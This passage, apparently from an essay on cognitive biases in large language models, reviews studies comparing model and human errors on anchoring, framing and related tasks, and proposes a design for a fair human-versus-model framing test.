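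The earliest models mostly gave answers that were neither correct nor tempting. Larger ones began to make the human mistake of giving the tempting wrong answer, and a late version of GPT-3 answered only 10.5 percent of the puzzles correctly. ChatGPT then reached 79.5 percent and GPT-4 97 percent. A model may have to become fairly capable before it can make a human error, and may stop making it as it improves further. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the developers had also changed the training.

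*(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) found a less human pattern of errors on twelve classic tasks. GPT-3.5 gave the typical human error in 21.7 percent of its answers and other wrong answers in 44.1 percent. For GPT-4, the figures were 4.2 and 15 percent. The seven models often gave different answers when asked the same question again, which the researchers count as another kind of irrationality. But they asked each model ten times, while experiments on people usually ask once, so they couldn't compare the models' inconsistency with people's.

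These results are now dated, but a later test doesn't support the idea that human biases are generally fading in models. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on six biases. Scores could range from −1 to 1, with positive scores indicating a shift in the same direction as people. Anchoring averaged 0.16 and was positive in all seven models, while framing averaged −0.34 and was negative in all seven. Reasoning models were no less biased than similar models without reasoning, though some reasoned only briefly. GPT-5.1, for example, used fewer than 120 tokens (words or fragments of words) on average.

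The framing result conflicts with the gain-loss experiments described earlier, where all six models erred in the same direction as people. Kraishan made 12,350 calls to the models but used only five items per bias, and rightly based the statistical tests for each bias on those five. No people answered the items. If the test materials had the wrong expected direction for some items, an ordinary framing effect would look like a reversal. Giving the same five items to a few hundred people would settle whether this happened.

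### A design that would answer the question

A fair test of gain-loss framing could work as follows:

1. Write 40 new decisions on varied topics. Give each in gain and loss wording with the same final outcomes, and use "exactly" to prevent an "at least" reading.
2. Write three paraphrases of each version, and vary the order and labels of the options.
3. Give people and models the same instructions and the same lists of decisions, in the same random orders. Each list would go to a model in one conversation, so that earlier questions can influence later ones as they do in people.
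4. Repeat the test a few weeks later with the same people, and in new conversations with the models. Change the frame for half of the decisions and keep the wording identical for the rest.
5. Use the strongest models available at the time, with reasoning switched on and off where possible, and record their versions and the date.
6. Compare people and models decision by decision. Report how many people switched and in which direction, as well as the averages.

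The unchanged half in step 4 measures how often choices change even when the frame stays the same. Suppose people change 35 percent of their choices when the frame changes and 20 percent when nothing changes, while a model changes 25 percent and 5 percent. People change their choices more often, but the frame adds 15 percentage points for them and 20 for the model. The direction of the changes would then show whether the added changes follow the usual human pattern.

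Answering many questions in a row can change people's choices, so *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling* analysed each participant's first choice separately. It found that 60 percent chose the gamble under loss wording and 38 percent under gain wording. The proposed test could run the same analysis for people and models.

*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) already uses parts of this design. In it, 115 people and four now-old models judged the same cases about rules such as "no vehicles in the park". Some received published cases and others newly written ones. The researchers ran each model 240 times, which again gives many answers from four respondents.

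Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer, on a much larger scale, in *CogGym*. They converted 258 published experiments into a standard format from which a program generates both a web page for people and a prompt for models. They tested 50 models released up to April 2026 and had 521 new participants repeat 15 of the experiments. The new participants' average answers matched the original ones better than Gemini 3.1 Pro's did (R² of 0.84 against 0.62), so unreliable human data can't explain all of the gap between people and the model.

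R² can mislead here because it ignores the direction and size of a difference. If people rate three items 2, 4 and 6 on average and a model rates them 6, 4 and 2, R² is a perfect 1. Wu and colleagues also compare the full spread of answers, which would reveal the mismatch.

Their experiments mostly concern common-sense judgments, such as who is to blame for an accident, and they reuse published materials. Gemini 3.1 Pro could name the source paper for 29 of 175 experiments, but recognising a study wasn't clearly linked to a closer match with people. The format could already present single framing decisions to both people and models. It can't yet handle tasks in which each step depends on the previous answer, such as the negotiations where AI agents took over their partner's role.
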